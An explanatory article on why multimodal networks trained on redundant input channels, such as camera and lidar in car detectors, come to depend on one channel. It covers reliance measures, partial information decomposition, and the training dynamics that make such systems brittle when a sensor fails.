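# Reliance on redundant input channels and what it predicts about brittleness

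## Redundant inputs, reliance and brittleness

Many machine-learning systems receive the same information through more than one input. A self-driving car can locate the vehicle ahead with both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A household robot may hear "pick up the cup" while its camera shows a table with only a cup on it. Designers often add overlapping inputs so that the system will keep working when one of them fails. Whether it does depends on which inputs it learned to use. Training usually rewards correct answers on data where every input works, and a network can often reach those answers while relying almost entirely on one input. Ordinary tests do not reveal this reliance because every input works there too.

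BEVFusion, a well-established detector for self-driving cars, is a clear case. It merges images from six cameras and measurements from a lidar into one bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, on which it marks cars, pedestrians and other objects. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own variant on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. BEVFusion concatenates the camera and lidar features, while the variant averages them and is trained on a mix of examples with both sensors and examples with only one. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, for both detectors and for UniBEV, a third detector from the same comparison.

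| Detector | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.011 | 0.564 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.200 | 0.645 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.582 |

With both sensors, BEVFusion and the variant score almost the same. Without the lidar, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, while the variant still detects a fair number of objects. The scores in the left-hand column don't predict this difference. If anything they are misleading, since UniBEV has the lowest score there and is the most robust to losing the lidar.

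### The basic terms

A *channel* is an input that a tester can supply, corrupt or remove separately from the others, such as a camera image, a joint-angle reading or a written instruction. A *modality* is a channel of a distinct kind, such as text, audio or lidar. Channels are *redundant* when they carry overlapping information about the quantity to be predicted in the system's training data. For example, the instruction and the image are redundant if every training scene has a single cup on the table, but not if there is a bowl next to the cup. Partial information decomposition tries to measure the degree of overlap by splitting information into shared, unique and joint parts.

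*Reliance* is how much a trained model's output or accuracy depends on a channel, and it only has a value relative to a stated intervention on that channel. The simplest intervention is removal. Write S(all) for the model's score with every channel present and S(all − j) for its score without channel j. Then

reliance on j = S(all) − S(all − j).

For BEVFusion this gives 0.658 for the lidar and 0.105 for the cameras. Other reliance scores use gentler interventions, or look inside the network.

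High reliance on a channel is not in itself a fault. Lidar cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, so a car that misreads traffic lights after losing its cameras lacks the information it needs. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance when a channel disappears, degrades or contradicts another, even though the remaining inputs would suffice for the task. Calling a system brittle therefore requires an estimate of what the remaining inputs can support, which usually comes from a *unimodal model* trained on the remaining modality alone. UniBEV can stand in for one here. It reaches 0.350 from the cameras, so at least 0.339 of BEVFusion's 0.658 drop comes from how the network uses its inputs. The rest may be a real lack of information, since lidar supplies the precise geometry.

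The pattern also appears in systems other than cars. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) covers 27 combinations of model and dataset, and tests systems trained with images after their images are removed. These systems generally did worse than models trained without images. The reported gap averaged 4.74 points of F1, a common accuracy measure, but ranged from 0.08 to 20.29, so some systems did almost as well.

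Two more terms describe how a model can become brittle. *Modality collapse* means that a model trained on several modalities ends up using only some of them. BEVFusion comes close to this, but its cameras still add something when the lidar is present. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the target in training but not in all the conditions in which people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned the positions. When the positions varied, its accuracy fell to chance.

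Shape, size and position all gave the right answer on the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have told the three rules apart. BEVFusion and its variant nearly tied for the same reason. But position was never a sensible way to recognise a star, whereas lidar is an excellent way to detect cars. Relying on lidar becomes a shortcut only if the vehicle will sometimes have to drive with it broken, blocked or wrong.

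### Redundant and complementary sensors

Engineers classified sensors by how their information overlaps long before neural networks were used to combine it. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) describes Durrant-Whyte's scheme, which has three classes. Two cameras that view different parts of a scene are complementary, because together they give a fuller picture. They are redundant where their views overlap, which increases confidence in what they both show. Cooperative sources, such as audio and video, combine into information more complex than either provides alone. The same pair of sensors can fall into different classes for different tasks. For example, a camera and lidar are largely redundant for the position of the car ahead but complementary for the colour of a traffic light.

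Redundant measurements are meant to improve precision and fault tolerance. The 2019 review *A Systematic Review of Perception System and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles Research* lists both among the reasons for fusing sensors in cars. Averaging two equally noisy readings with independent errors halves the variance of the error. The argument for fault tolerance is that two sensors are unlikely to fail on the same trip. If each fails on 1% of trips, independently of the other, both fail on only 0.01%.

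The weak assumption in the example is that the sensors fail independently. Jones (2025) points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, that redundancy cannot push the failure rate below the rate of failures that hit every unit at once. These common-cause failures typically make up about a tenth of all failures, which puts a floor of 0.1% on the failure rate in the example. With two sensors the rate is about 0.108%, and a third lowers it only to about 0.100%.

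Redundant sensors in cars can share many common causes of failure. For example, ten cameras can sit behind the same dirty windscreen, as the web guide *Sensor Fusion* notes. Calibration errors are subtler because they shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor still appears healthy, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults.

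This arithmetic assumes that the detector can work with whichever sensor survives, but BEVFusion cannot work with the camera alone. A lidar failure is enough to stop detection, so in the example the system fails on at least 1% of trips, the same as with no backup. The cameras improve accuracy while the lidar works but give almost no protection when it fails. *Sensor Fusion* reserves the word "redundancy" for systems that still meet a defined requirement after a failure, and by that standard BEVFusion's cameras do not back up its lidar. Redundant information in the data does not make a trained system fault tolerant, so fault tolerance has to be checked in the system itself.

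### Removal, corruption and conflict

There are three ways to test reliance on an input channel. *Removal* takes the channel away, usually by feeding in zeros or a placeholder. *Corruption* degrades it with fog, blur, noise or a sparser lidar scan. *Conflict* leaves it looking valid but makes it contradict another channel.

Blanking a channel, adding noise to it and making two channels conflict are better thought of as different tests than as mild and severe versions of one, because they put different demands on the network. A blank channel is easy to recognise, and a network trained with blanks can learn to switch to the other inputs. A noisy channel is harder to recognise, so its bad data mix with the good. When two channels conflict, both look normal, so the result depends on which one usually dominates.

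Car detectors that differ greatly when a sensor is removed can perform similarly when inputs are corrupted. Essl and colleagues also tested the detectors on five kinds of corruption at three strengths and averaged the share of the clean score each one kept. BEVFusion kept 74.9% and the averaging variant 76.8%, although their scores had differed by a factor of eighteen when the lidar was removed. UniBEV ranked first of the six detectors tested when the lidar scan was thinned most severely, but last under the strongest motion blur.

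Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, separates the two more deliberately. Two copies of one network learned to detect events in eight channels of vibration data from earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and industrial machinery. Both were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a real event above a non-event, so 0.5 is chance. Both scored 1.000 on clean data. With four of the eight sensors removed, the copy trained in the ordinary way fell to 0.741, while the copy trained with sensors randomly blanked out fell only to 0.982.

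This result matches the one for the car detectors. Kurosawa also gave a plain convolutional network, a standard and much simpler design, the same training with blanks, and it did just as well with four sensors gone, scoring 0.986. When he added noise somewhat stronger than the signal, the simple network dropped to 0.572, barely above guessing, while the more elaborate one held at 0.939. Testing only for sensor loss would not have revealed this difference. The noise was a harsher condition than one corrupted channel among healthy ones, because it covered the whole recording and left no clean sensor to rely on.

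Removal and conflict tests can give even more sharply different results for a single model. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that uses a small language model to combine a speaker's transcript, voice and face and judge whether their sentiment is positive or negative. When all three agreed, the system was right 90–98% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the words suggested the wrong sentiment but the face or voice suggested the right one, as in sarcasm, it was right only 17–59% of the time. When the researchers removed the transcript, the same model was right 63–87% of the time on this kind of clip.

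This model would pass a removal test, because it copes without text, but fail a conflict test, because text overrides evidence that it can demonstrably read. Both results are correct. Conflict scores need careful handling, though, since testers choose the clips because their words mislead. On a related set of clips, Wang and colleagues got 94.4% right by reversing a text-only model's answers, without using face or voice. A comparison of results with and without the transcript is much harder to fake.

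### Early and late fusion

How a network combines its channels affects what happens when one fails. In *early fusion*, the network combines them at the input. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026), a study of sensor-guided radio links, does this by stacking the data from all its sensors into one block before extracting any features. In *late fusion*, each channel first passes through its own network, and the system then combines the results. Some researchers use the term for combining the networks' internal features, while others reserve it for combining their final predictions.

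*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) argues that when each channel produces its own prediction, as in late fusion, a designer can leave out the prediction of a missing channel, and a noisy channel does not directly disturb the others. Some evidence supports this. In *MiMIC*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained two systems to find images that match a written query. The early-fusion system fed image features and captions together into a language model, while the late-fusion system encoded them separately and added the results. When the images had no captions, the early-fusion system's recall within its first hundred results was 9.52%, against 34.77% for the late-fusion system. However, the late-fusion system tended to place text and images about the same thing far apart, and its overall results on the benchmark were worse.

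Giving each sensor its own network doesn't guarantee robustness to sensor failure, either. BEVFusion does this and joins the features afterwards, so it counts as late fusion in the broader sense, but it still breaks when the lidar fails. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) explains that the layers after the join normally receive a block of numbers in which both halves are active. When the lidar half turns to zeros, the whole block differs from the usual input, and the unreliable features pass into later layers. Combining only the final predictions avoids this problem but discards detail from each channel that could have helped correct errors in the others.

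### Where the question comes from

Sensor fusion grew up in engineering, much of it military, and its classical methods made each sensor's contribution explicit. A standard robot-localisation model, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present it, multiplies one term per reading:

p(z | x, m) = p(z₁ | x, m) × p(z₂ | x, m) × … × p(zₙ | x, m)

Here x is the robot's position, m is the map, and each term gives the probability of one reading zᵢ if the robot were at x. The formula assumes that the readings err independently, which is not exactly true, according to the textbook. If a reading is missing, its term drops out and the others keep their meaning, whereas a neural network trained end to end has no separate term to drop.

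Geirhos and colleagues brought together failures, reported under many names, in which learned systems used something other than the intended input. Some of their examples don't involve computers. In one, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Colour and odour were redundant channels in that maze, and the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell.

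Work on modality collapse raised the same concern about models with several inputs. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) traces the earliest reports of collapse to generative models around 2019. By 2020 other researchers had found classifiers that did worse with several modalities than with the best single one. Chaudhuri and colleagues also warn that a model may stop working altogether if the modality it depends on is missing.

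Two questions remain. The first is how to measure reliance, given that removal, corruption and conflict can rank the same models differently. The second is whether the measurement forecasts failure. If reliance means the drop in score when a channel disappears, then it predicts that drop by definition. A useful forecast must use a measurement on a working system to predict the effect of a fault that nobody has tried yet. Wang and colleagues' sentiment model, for example, performed well without text, but that result did not predict how badly it would do when the text was present and wrong.

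## How much information two channels share

Information theory measures the overlap between two redundant channels as *mutual information*, I(X;Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If a camera always shows whether the road ahead is blocked, and blocked and clear roads are equally common, the image carries one bit about the road. Processing a channel cannot add information to it, as Wen, Li and colleagues note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), so I(X;Y) limits how much any model can work out about Y from X alone.

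### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two channels X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into four parts. Redundancy, R, is the information that either channel gives on its own. The unique parts, U₁ and U₂, are the information that only channel 1 or only channel 2 gives. Synergy, S, is the information available only from both channels together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy and synergy with letters. Two letters with the same message are redundant, whereas an encrypted letter and a letter explaining how to decrypt it are synergistic, because neither is useful alone.

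The four parts have to satisfy three identities:

R + U₁ = I(X₁;Y)

R + U₂ = I(X₂;Y)

R + U₁ + U₂ + S = I(X₁,X₂;Y)

If channel 1 disappears, U₁ + S is lost and R + U₂ remains. This distinction helps separate brittleness from a lack of information. No model can recover U₁ + S from channel 2, but a robust one should still use the R + U₂ that channel 2 carries. The accuracy of a unimodal model trained on channel 2 estimates the best accuracy possible from that information.

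The three equations are not enough to determine all four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives R − S, the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either. If the difference is zero, the channels could have no redundancy and no synergy, or one bit of each. Calculating R requires a definition of what counts as shared information.

### Defining redundancy

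Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, applied PID to multimodal machine learning using a definition from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*:

R = max over q in Δₚ of [ I_q(X₁;Y) + I_q(X₂;Y) − I_q(X₁,X₂;Y) ]

Here p is the true joint distribution of the two channels and the target. Δₚ is the set of all joint distributions q that keep each channel's true relation to the target, so that q(x₁,y) = p(x₁,y) and q(x₂,y) = p(x₂,y). The pairing between the two channels can vary.

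The optimization changes which readings of channel 1 occur with which readings of channel 2, while preserving the information each channel gives about the target on its own. It searches for the pairing in which the two together give the least information about the target. *Properties of Unique Information* (2019) describes the result as a way of combining the channels with no synergy. S is the additional information the real pairing gives, and the identities then give U₁ and U₂.

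Bertschinger and colleagues ignore how the two channels' readings actually pair up because they think unique information ought to be useful for something. If channel 1 has unique information, there should be some decision on which a person who sees only channel 1 can do better than a person who sees only channel 2. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each channel relates to the target, so two channels with identical relations to the target have no unique information.

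### Three binary cases

In the simplest examples, the two inputs and the target are single bits. In the copy case, both inputs equal the target. In the AND and XOR cases, the inputs are independent coin flips. With AND, the target is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and with XOR, it is 1 only when they differ.

| Target | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
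| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copy and XOR are the extremes. If the two inputs are copies, losing one removes no information. If the answer is the XOR of the two inputs, a model that loses one can only guess, but this does not make it brittle, because the remaining input is useless by itself.

For AND, the target is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and the two inputs together remove all of it. If one input is 0, the target is 0, and if that input is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average that leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so a single input provides 0.311 bits. Both inputs relate to the target in the same way, so neither has unique information, and all 0.311 bits count as redundancy. The remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

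The re-pairing behind this result makes the two inputs always equal. Half the time both are 0 and the target is 0, and the other half both are 1 and the target is 0 or 1 equally often. Each input still relates to the target exactly as before, but the second now adds no information about the target once the first is known.

### Estimates for real datasets

Real datasets need estimators because it is impossible to list the probability of every possible image. Liang and colleagues built two. The first sorts inputs into a limited number of clusters and solves the optimization exactly on those clusters. The second trains neural networks to represent the re-paired distribution and uses single-channel classifiers to preserve each channel's relation to the target.

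Both estimators get the AND and XOR values right, but they are much less accurate on high-dimensional synthetic data. When the labels depended only on shared information, the true redundancy was 0.58 bits, but the clustering method gave 0.16 and the neural one 0.29. Both identified redundancy as the largest part, so the estimated proportions are more trustworthy than the estimated amounts. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) also describes earlier methods as computationally intensive and inaccurate for high-dimensional inputs, and proposes transforming the data into a form that makes the optimization easier.

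With that caution, these are some of Liang and colleagues' estimates, in bits:

| Dataset and task | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST: recognise a digit from image and sound | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| MOSEI: judge sentiment in video clips | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| ENRICO: classify app screens | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| MUSTARD: detect sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
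| VQA 2.0: answer questions about images | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 4.92 |

All five datasets are mixtures, though some lean heavily toward one type of information. If the estimates are accurate, removing the sound from AV-MNIST would leave 91% of the information, while removing the image (channel 1) would leave only 11%. ENRICO is more balanced, and either input alone would keep more than half. Synergy dominates VQA 2.0 because its designers paired the same question with different images, so even a very good model should be expected to perform much worse without the image.

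Liang and colleagues also asked people to rate the four parts on 50 examples from each of six datasets, and rescaled the ratings to match the estimated totals. The ratings and the estimates had the same largest part in four of the six datasets, but they could still differ a lot on redundancy. For AV-MNIST, redundancy was 0.57 bits according to the ratings and 0.10 bits according to the estimate.

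A simulated robot task comes closer to the overlap that engineers plan for. An arm pushes a puck while a model estimates the puck's position from camera images, force readings and the position of the arm's tip. The images carried an estimated 1.79 bits of unique information, the other inputs carried little, and redundancy was high. The other inputs therefore largely repeat what the camera shows, but they could not replace it.

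### Representation and rival definitions

The decomposition depends on what counts as a channel. Liang and colleagues demonstrate this with points drawn from two round clusters on opposite sides of the origin, where the task is to identify which cluster a point came from. If the channels are the horizontal and vertical coordinates and the clusters lie along the diagonal, the channels have both redundancy and synergy. If the channels are instead the angle of a line through the origin and the point's signed distance along that line, the angle alone gives no information about which side the point is on. Redundancy cannot exceed the information the angle provides, so it drops to zero, although the total information is the same.

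Changing to polar coordinates affects the result because it mixes the two original channels. Reversibly recoding one channel at a time, such as converting a lidar's distances from metres to feet, leaves the result unchanged under every measure that Liardi and colleagues reviewed. In practice, recoding often loses information. In the robot task, the clustering estimator gave values that were too low because clusters described the sensor time series poorly.

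Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies more of the proposed requirements than any other, but critics think it overstates redundancy, a concern that *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) raises. For the AND function, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, list redundancies of 0, 0.08 and 0.31 bits under different measures. The information lost by removing channel X₁ is the same under all of them, because U₁ + S always equals I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

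Another of Van Santen and colleagues' examples shows how a high R can mislead an engineer. Two sensors each give a yes-or-no reading that is wrong 10% of the time, so each carries 0.531 bits. Together they still carry 0.531 bits if they always make the same mistakes, but 0.742 if their mistakes are independent, because two readings that agree are then wrong only about 1% of the time. Bertschinger and colleagues' R is 0.531 in both cases. The extra 0.211 bits from independent mistakes are counted as synergy, though they are much of the reason for fitting a second sensor.

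Their measure also handles only two channels, so the sensors in a car with cameras, lidar and radar have to be analysed in groups, for example by comparing one sensor with all the others together.

### Missing data

Estimates can also be wrong because of which examples reach the dataset. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) show this with XOR in *ICYM2I*. They hid the second input and the target on 80% of examples where the first input was 1, but on only 20% where it was 0. In the remaining complete examples, the first input is usually 0, so the second input equals the target 80% of the time. The second input therefore looks informative by itself, although it isn't in the full data. The estimated synergy fell from 0.99 to 0.62 bits, and one input appeared to have 0.34 bits of unique information.

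The same treatment biased the redundancy estimate for AND downward, from 0.26 to 0.15 bits. Choi and colleagues correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of example that are often incomplete, which brought the AND estimate back up to 0.27 bits.

The correction made a large difference in hospital data used to detect structural heart disease from electrocardiograms and chest X-rays. Only 12,587 of 98,397 patients had an X-ray on record. When only complete records were used, redundancy made up a little under half of the estimated information. After correction, it made up more than four fifths, and the share unique to X-rays fell from about 5% to 1.8%.

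Reweighting works only if the recorded variables explain why data are missing. Choi and colleagues give the example of a lidar that fails in extreme weather. The correction can account for weather that is visible on video, but it may not account for a cause the camera cannot capture, such as temperature. Reweighting also needs at least some complete examples from the bad conditions.

### Redundancy that disappears in fog

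Even a perfect estimate of R describes only the conditions in the data. Suppose two cameras both show whether the road is blocked, perfectly in clear weather and not at all in fog. On clear-weather recordings, R is 1 bit, and each camera looks like a complete backup for the other. In fog, R is zero because the fog obscures both cameras' views, so neither can back up the other.

R can stay high and hide the problem even when the data include some fog. If 5% of trips are foggy, R over all trips is 0.95 bits, still close to the maximum. Independent faults that blank each camera on 5% of trips would give the same R, but then one camera could nearly always cover for the other. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, argue more generally that dataset averages conceal large differences between examples. Estimating R separately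 for clear and foggy trips would expose the problem, provided that the dataset includes foggy trips. Choi and colleagues warn that curators of driving datasets may filter out recordings with sensor failures, which extreme weather often causes.

### Redundancy in the data and its use by a model

As Liang and colleagues stress, PID measures properties of a dataset that exist before anyone trains a model, so it can't show which channel a particular model uses. In the copy case, one model could read only the first input, another only the second, and a third could check both and use whichever is available. All three would be perfectly accurate, and R would be 1 bit in every case. If the first input went blank, the first model would have to guess, while the other two would be unaffected. Liang and colleagues also apply PID to models' predictions in place of the true labels, but that would not distinguish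 these three models, because their predictions are identical.

BEVFusion also fails to use much of the information in its camera images, since UniBEV detected far more than BEVFusion did from the same images when the lidar was removed. Yang and colleagues found signs that this is common when a network is trained on several modalities jointly. When half the examples had redundant information and half had unique information, joint training did worse than the other approaches they compared, including training a separate model for each modality and combining the predictions. They attribute this to the most easily learned modality dominating training, which leaves the network poorly able to use the same information from the other modalities.

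## Why training settles on one channel

A model with only two weights is enough to show how one channel comes to dominate when both carry the same information. Suppose the target is a number z that varies from example to example, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model receives two inputs, 2z and z. They are fully redundant, since halving the strong input or copying the weak one gives the target exactly. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

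prediction = w₁ × 2z + w₂ × z = (2w₁ + w₂)z

Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 predicts perfectly. Training has to end at one of these pairs, and the data do not determine which.

### One layer and two layers

Write e = 1 − 2w₁ − w₂ for the part of the target that the model does not yet explain. The average squared error is e². Gradient descent on half of it, in very small steps, changes the weights at these rates:

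rate of change of w₁ = 2e

rate of change of w₂ = e

If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always twice w₂. Learning stops when e reaches zero, so 2(2w₂) + w₂ = 1, which gives w₂ = 0.2 and w₁ = 0.4. The strong input then supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80% of the prediction, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and also makes each unit of that weight add more to the prediction.

Now give each input its own path with two layers, so that each weight is a product of two factors, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. The two factors in a path are equal, and each product starts at 0.0001. (A start at exactly zero would leave the model stuck, because the gradient of each factor is proportional to the other.) Gradient descent changes a₁ at the rate 2e × b₁ and b₁ at the rate 2e × a₁, so their product changes at the rate 2e(a₁² + b₁²). With equal factors that is 4e × w₁, and the same steps for the weak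 input give half the rate:

rate of change of w₁ = 4e × w₁

rate of change of w₂ = 2e × w₂

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, like savings with compound interest, and the strong channel has twice the interest rate. Whenever w₂ doubles, w₁ quadruples. By the time w₂ has grown by a factor g, w₁ has grown by g², and learning stops when

2 × 0.0001 × g² + 0.0001 × g = 1

The solution is g ≈ 70.5. The weak input's weight has grown seventyfold but is only 0.007. The strong input's weight has grown about 5,000-fold, to 0.496, and supplies 99.3% of the prediction.

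| Model | Share from 2z | Share from z | Prediction if 2z is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 80% | 20% | 0.2z |
| Two layers | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.007z |

Both models are perfect while both inputs work. Either would also be perfect if trained on the weak input z alone, because z's weight would keep growing until it reached 1. In joint training, that weight stops growing early because the strong input removes the error e that drives the growth of both weights. The two-layer model is therefore brittle in the strict sense, because it fails without the strong input even though the weak input would be enough.

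Smaller starting weights make the result more lopsided. If the products start at 0.01, the strong input ends up contributing 93% of the prediction, and if they start at 0.000001, it contributes 99.93%. A smaller start gives the faster channel more time to outgrow the other before the error approaches zero.

The split also depends on whether the inputs have separate paths. If they first combine in a shared unit, so that the prediction is c(a₁ × 2z + a₂ × z), c speeds up both input weights equally. When the weights start very small, the split returns to about 80:20. This is a small version of early fusion. It keeps the weak input in use, but the model still loses four fifths of its prediction when the strong input disappears.

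### The unimodal phase

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2023) generalizes this example. A deep linear network has many layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Its training still shows the same runaway growth as the two-layer model. With late fusion and small starting weights, the network learns one channel, makes almost no progress for a while, then learns the other. The period between learning the first channel and learning the second is called the *unimodal phase*.

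For a two-layer network in which channels A and B are single numbers and A is the faster, their formula for the timing reduces to

t_B / t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / |c_B − c_A × c_AB / v_A|

Here t_A and t_B are the times at which the network learns each channel. c_A and c_B are the covariances of the channels with the target, both positive, c_AB is the covariance between the channels, and v_A is the variance of A. The numerator is A's advantage in speed. The denominator is B's covariance with the error that remains after the network has fitted A as well as it can.

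For the inputs 2z and z, the denominator is 1 − 2 × 2/4 = 0, so the ratio is infinite and the network never learns the weak channel. If the strong channel is instead 2(z + n), where the noise n has variance 0.1, then v_A is 4.4, the denominator is 0.091, and the network takes 12 times as long to learn the weak channel as the strong one. If the noise has variance 0.01, it takes 102 times as long. The more redundant the two channels are, the longer the network depends on one of them, because less error remains for the other to correct.

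The noisy version also shows that a network can learn the worse channel first. It starts with the strong input, even though only the weak input gives the target exactly. Zhang and colleagues call this a superficial modality preference. The order depends on each input's covariance with the target, which grows with the input's scale, and not on how much each channel could reduce the error.

They also found that the unimodal phase lasts longer when the channels are fused deeper in the network, and that a network that fuses them at the input learns both at once.

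In principle, the phase in which the network relies on one channel ends unless the other channel is an exact copy. In practice, engineers may stop training before a network that needs 12 times as long to learn its second channel has learned it. Zhang and colleagues identify a worse case, in which the network has so many weights relative to the training data that it can fit the targets, including their noise, from the first channel alone. No training error then remains, so the bias toward that channel becomes permanent.

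### Modality competition

These linear models learn the stronger signal first. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that in a nonlinear network the outcome also depends on chance. Their network uses two modalities to sort examples into K classes. Each modality has its own encoder, a single layer of neurons with a smoothed ReLU activation, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. Each modality's signal is strong enough to identify the class in all but a small fraction μ of examples.

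A network trained on one modality alone learns it about as well as possible, with a test error close to μ. Joint training also reaches zero training error, but for each class, usually only one modality's encoder learns the relevant feature, while the other stays near its random starting weights. The jointly trained network's test error is roughly a weighted average of the two single-modality errors, so training on both modalities does no better than training on the better one alone.

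The reason lies in how the encoders grow. Let Γ be the match between an encoder's best neuron and the feature it should detect. Early in training, each step changes it approximately as

Γ(next) = Γ + ηA × Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3

where η is the learning rate and A is a factor of roughly constant size. With q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of Γ, which is faster than exponential. Suppose that two equally strong modalities start with matches of 0.011 and 0.010. When the leader reaches 1, the other has reached only about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become a tenfold lead. In the two-layer linear model, two equally strong inputs grow at the same rate, and a 10% lead would stay at 10%.

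Small differences in the random initialization can therefore decide which modality the network learns. A stronger signal makes a modality more likely to be learned, but Huang and colleagues show that even a much weaker one has some chance. The modalities also compete separately for each class, so one network can identify some classes from images and others from text. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this when they classified products from pictures and descriptions. For a few classes, such as "fabric", the jointly trained image encoder scored zero, although a network trained on images alone recognised some of the examples.

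The theorem guarantees less than its description suggests. It states that the losing modality's encoder is wrong at least 1/K of the time, which Huang and colleagues compare to random guessing. But a random guess among K classes is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. An encoder that missed one class entirely and learned the rest would have an error rate of 1/K.

### Gradient starvation

The same process can happen between features within a single channel. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it *gradient starvation* and warned that frequent features can keep a network from learning rare but very informative ones. Its mathematics assumed a single data point per class. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory of how a network minimizes its loss using some of the predictive features and fails to discover others.

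Their theory concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With this loss, a training example changes the network in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already assigns to the right answer. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the change becomes fifty times smaller. Once an easy feature has made the network confident on an example, the network learns little about any other feature from that example. In the stars and moons experiment that Geirhos and colleagues described, learning position could have kept the network from learning shape in this way.

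The gradient never quite reaches zero, so a starved feature still learns, but very slowly. It learns faster from examples that the dominant feature gets wrong, because the gradient stays large on them. When the channels are perfectly redundant, there are no such examples, so the starved feature learns slowest.

### Greedy learning in real networks

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on deep networks with two inputs. The hypothesis was that a network comes to rely on whichever channel it learns from faster and then stops learning from the other. Each channel has its own branch, which makes its own prediction, and the branches exchange information at several layers.

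To find how much the branch for channel 0 depends on channel 1, they replaced the information arriving from channel 1 with its average over the training set. The *conditional utilization rate* of channel 1 given channel 0 is the relative drop in that branch's accuracy A:

u(1 | 0) = [A(with channel 1) − A(without channel 1)] / A(with channel 1)

One network learned to recognise hand gestures from colour (RGB) video and depth video. The RGB branch lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy when cut off from depth, so the rate for depth given RGB was 0.63. The depth branch barely changed when cut off from RGB, so the rate for RGB given depth was only 0.01. The difference between the two rates, 0.62, measures the imbalance.

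Wu and colleagues trained 80 networks on digits, 27 on three-dimensional objects and 60 on gestures, with various learning rates and random starts. The table gives the size of the average imbalance for each task. The accuracies come from separate runs at a fixed learning rate.

| Task | Channels | Average imbalance | Accuracy, best single channel | Accuracy, both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Coloured image, grey image | 0.3 | 99.1% | 45.3% |
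| Objects | Front view, rear view | 0.1 | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Gestures | RGB video, depth video | 0.4 | 77.6% | 79.8% |

On gestures, the most lopsided task, the joint network still beat the best single-channel one, so its accuracy didn't reveal the imbalance. Accuracy did reveal it on the digits task, where colour was nearly enough to identify the digit in the training images but was only weakly related to it in the test images. A network given only the coloured images scored 41%. Adding the grey images, which are enough for 99% accuracy on their own, raised this to just 45%.

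To measure how fast each channel is learned, Wu and colleagues defined a *conditional learning speed*. For the layers that bring in the other channel's information and for the branch itself, they divided the squared size of the gradient by the squared size of the weights at each training step and summed the results over training. The conditional learning speed is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. Across runs, the imbalance in speed had much the same distribution as the imbalance in utilization. This is only a correlation, but training steps designed to speed up the neglected channel also reduced the imbalance in utilization, which supports the idea that speed is the cause.

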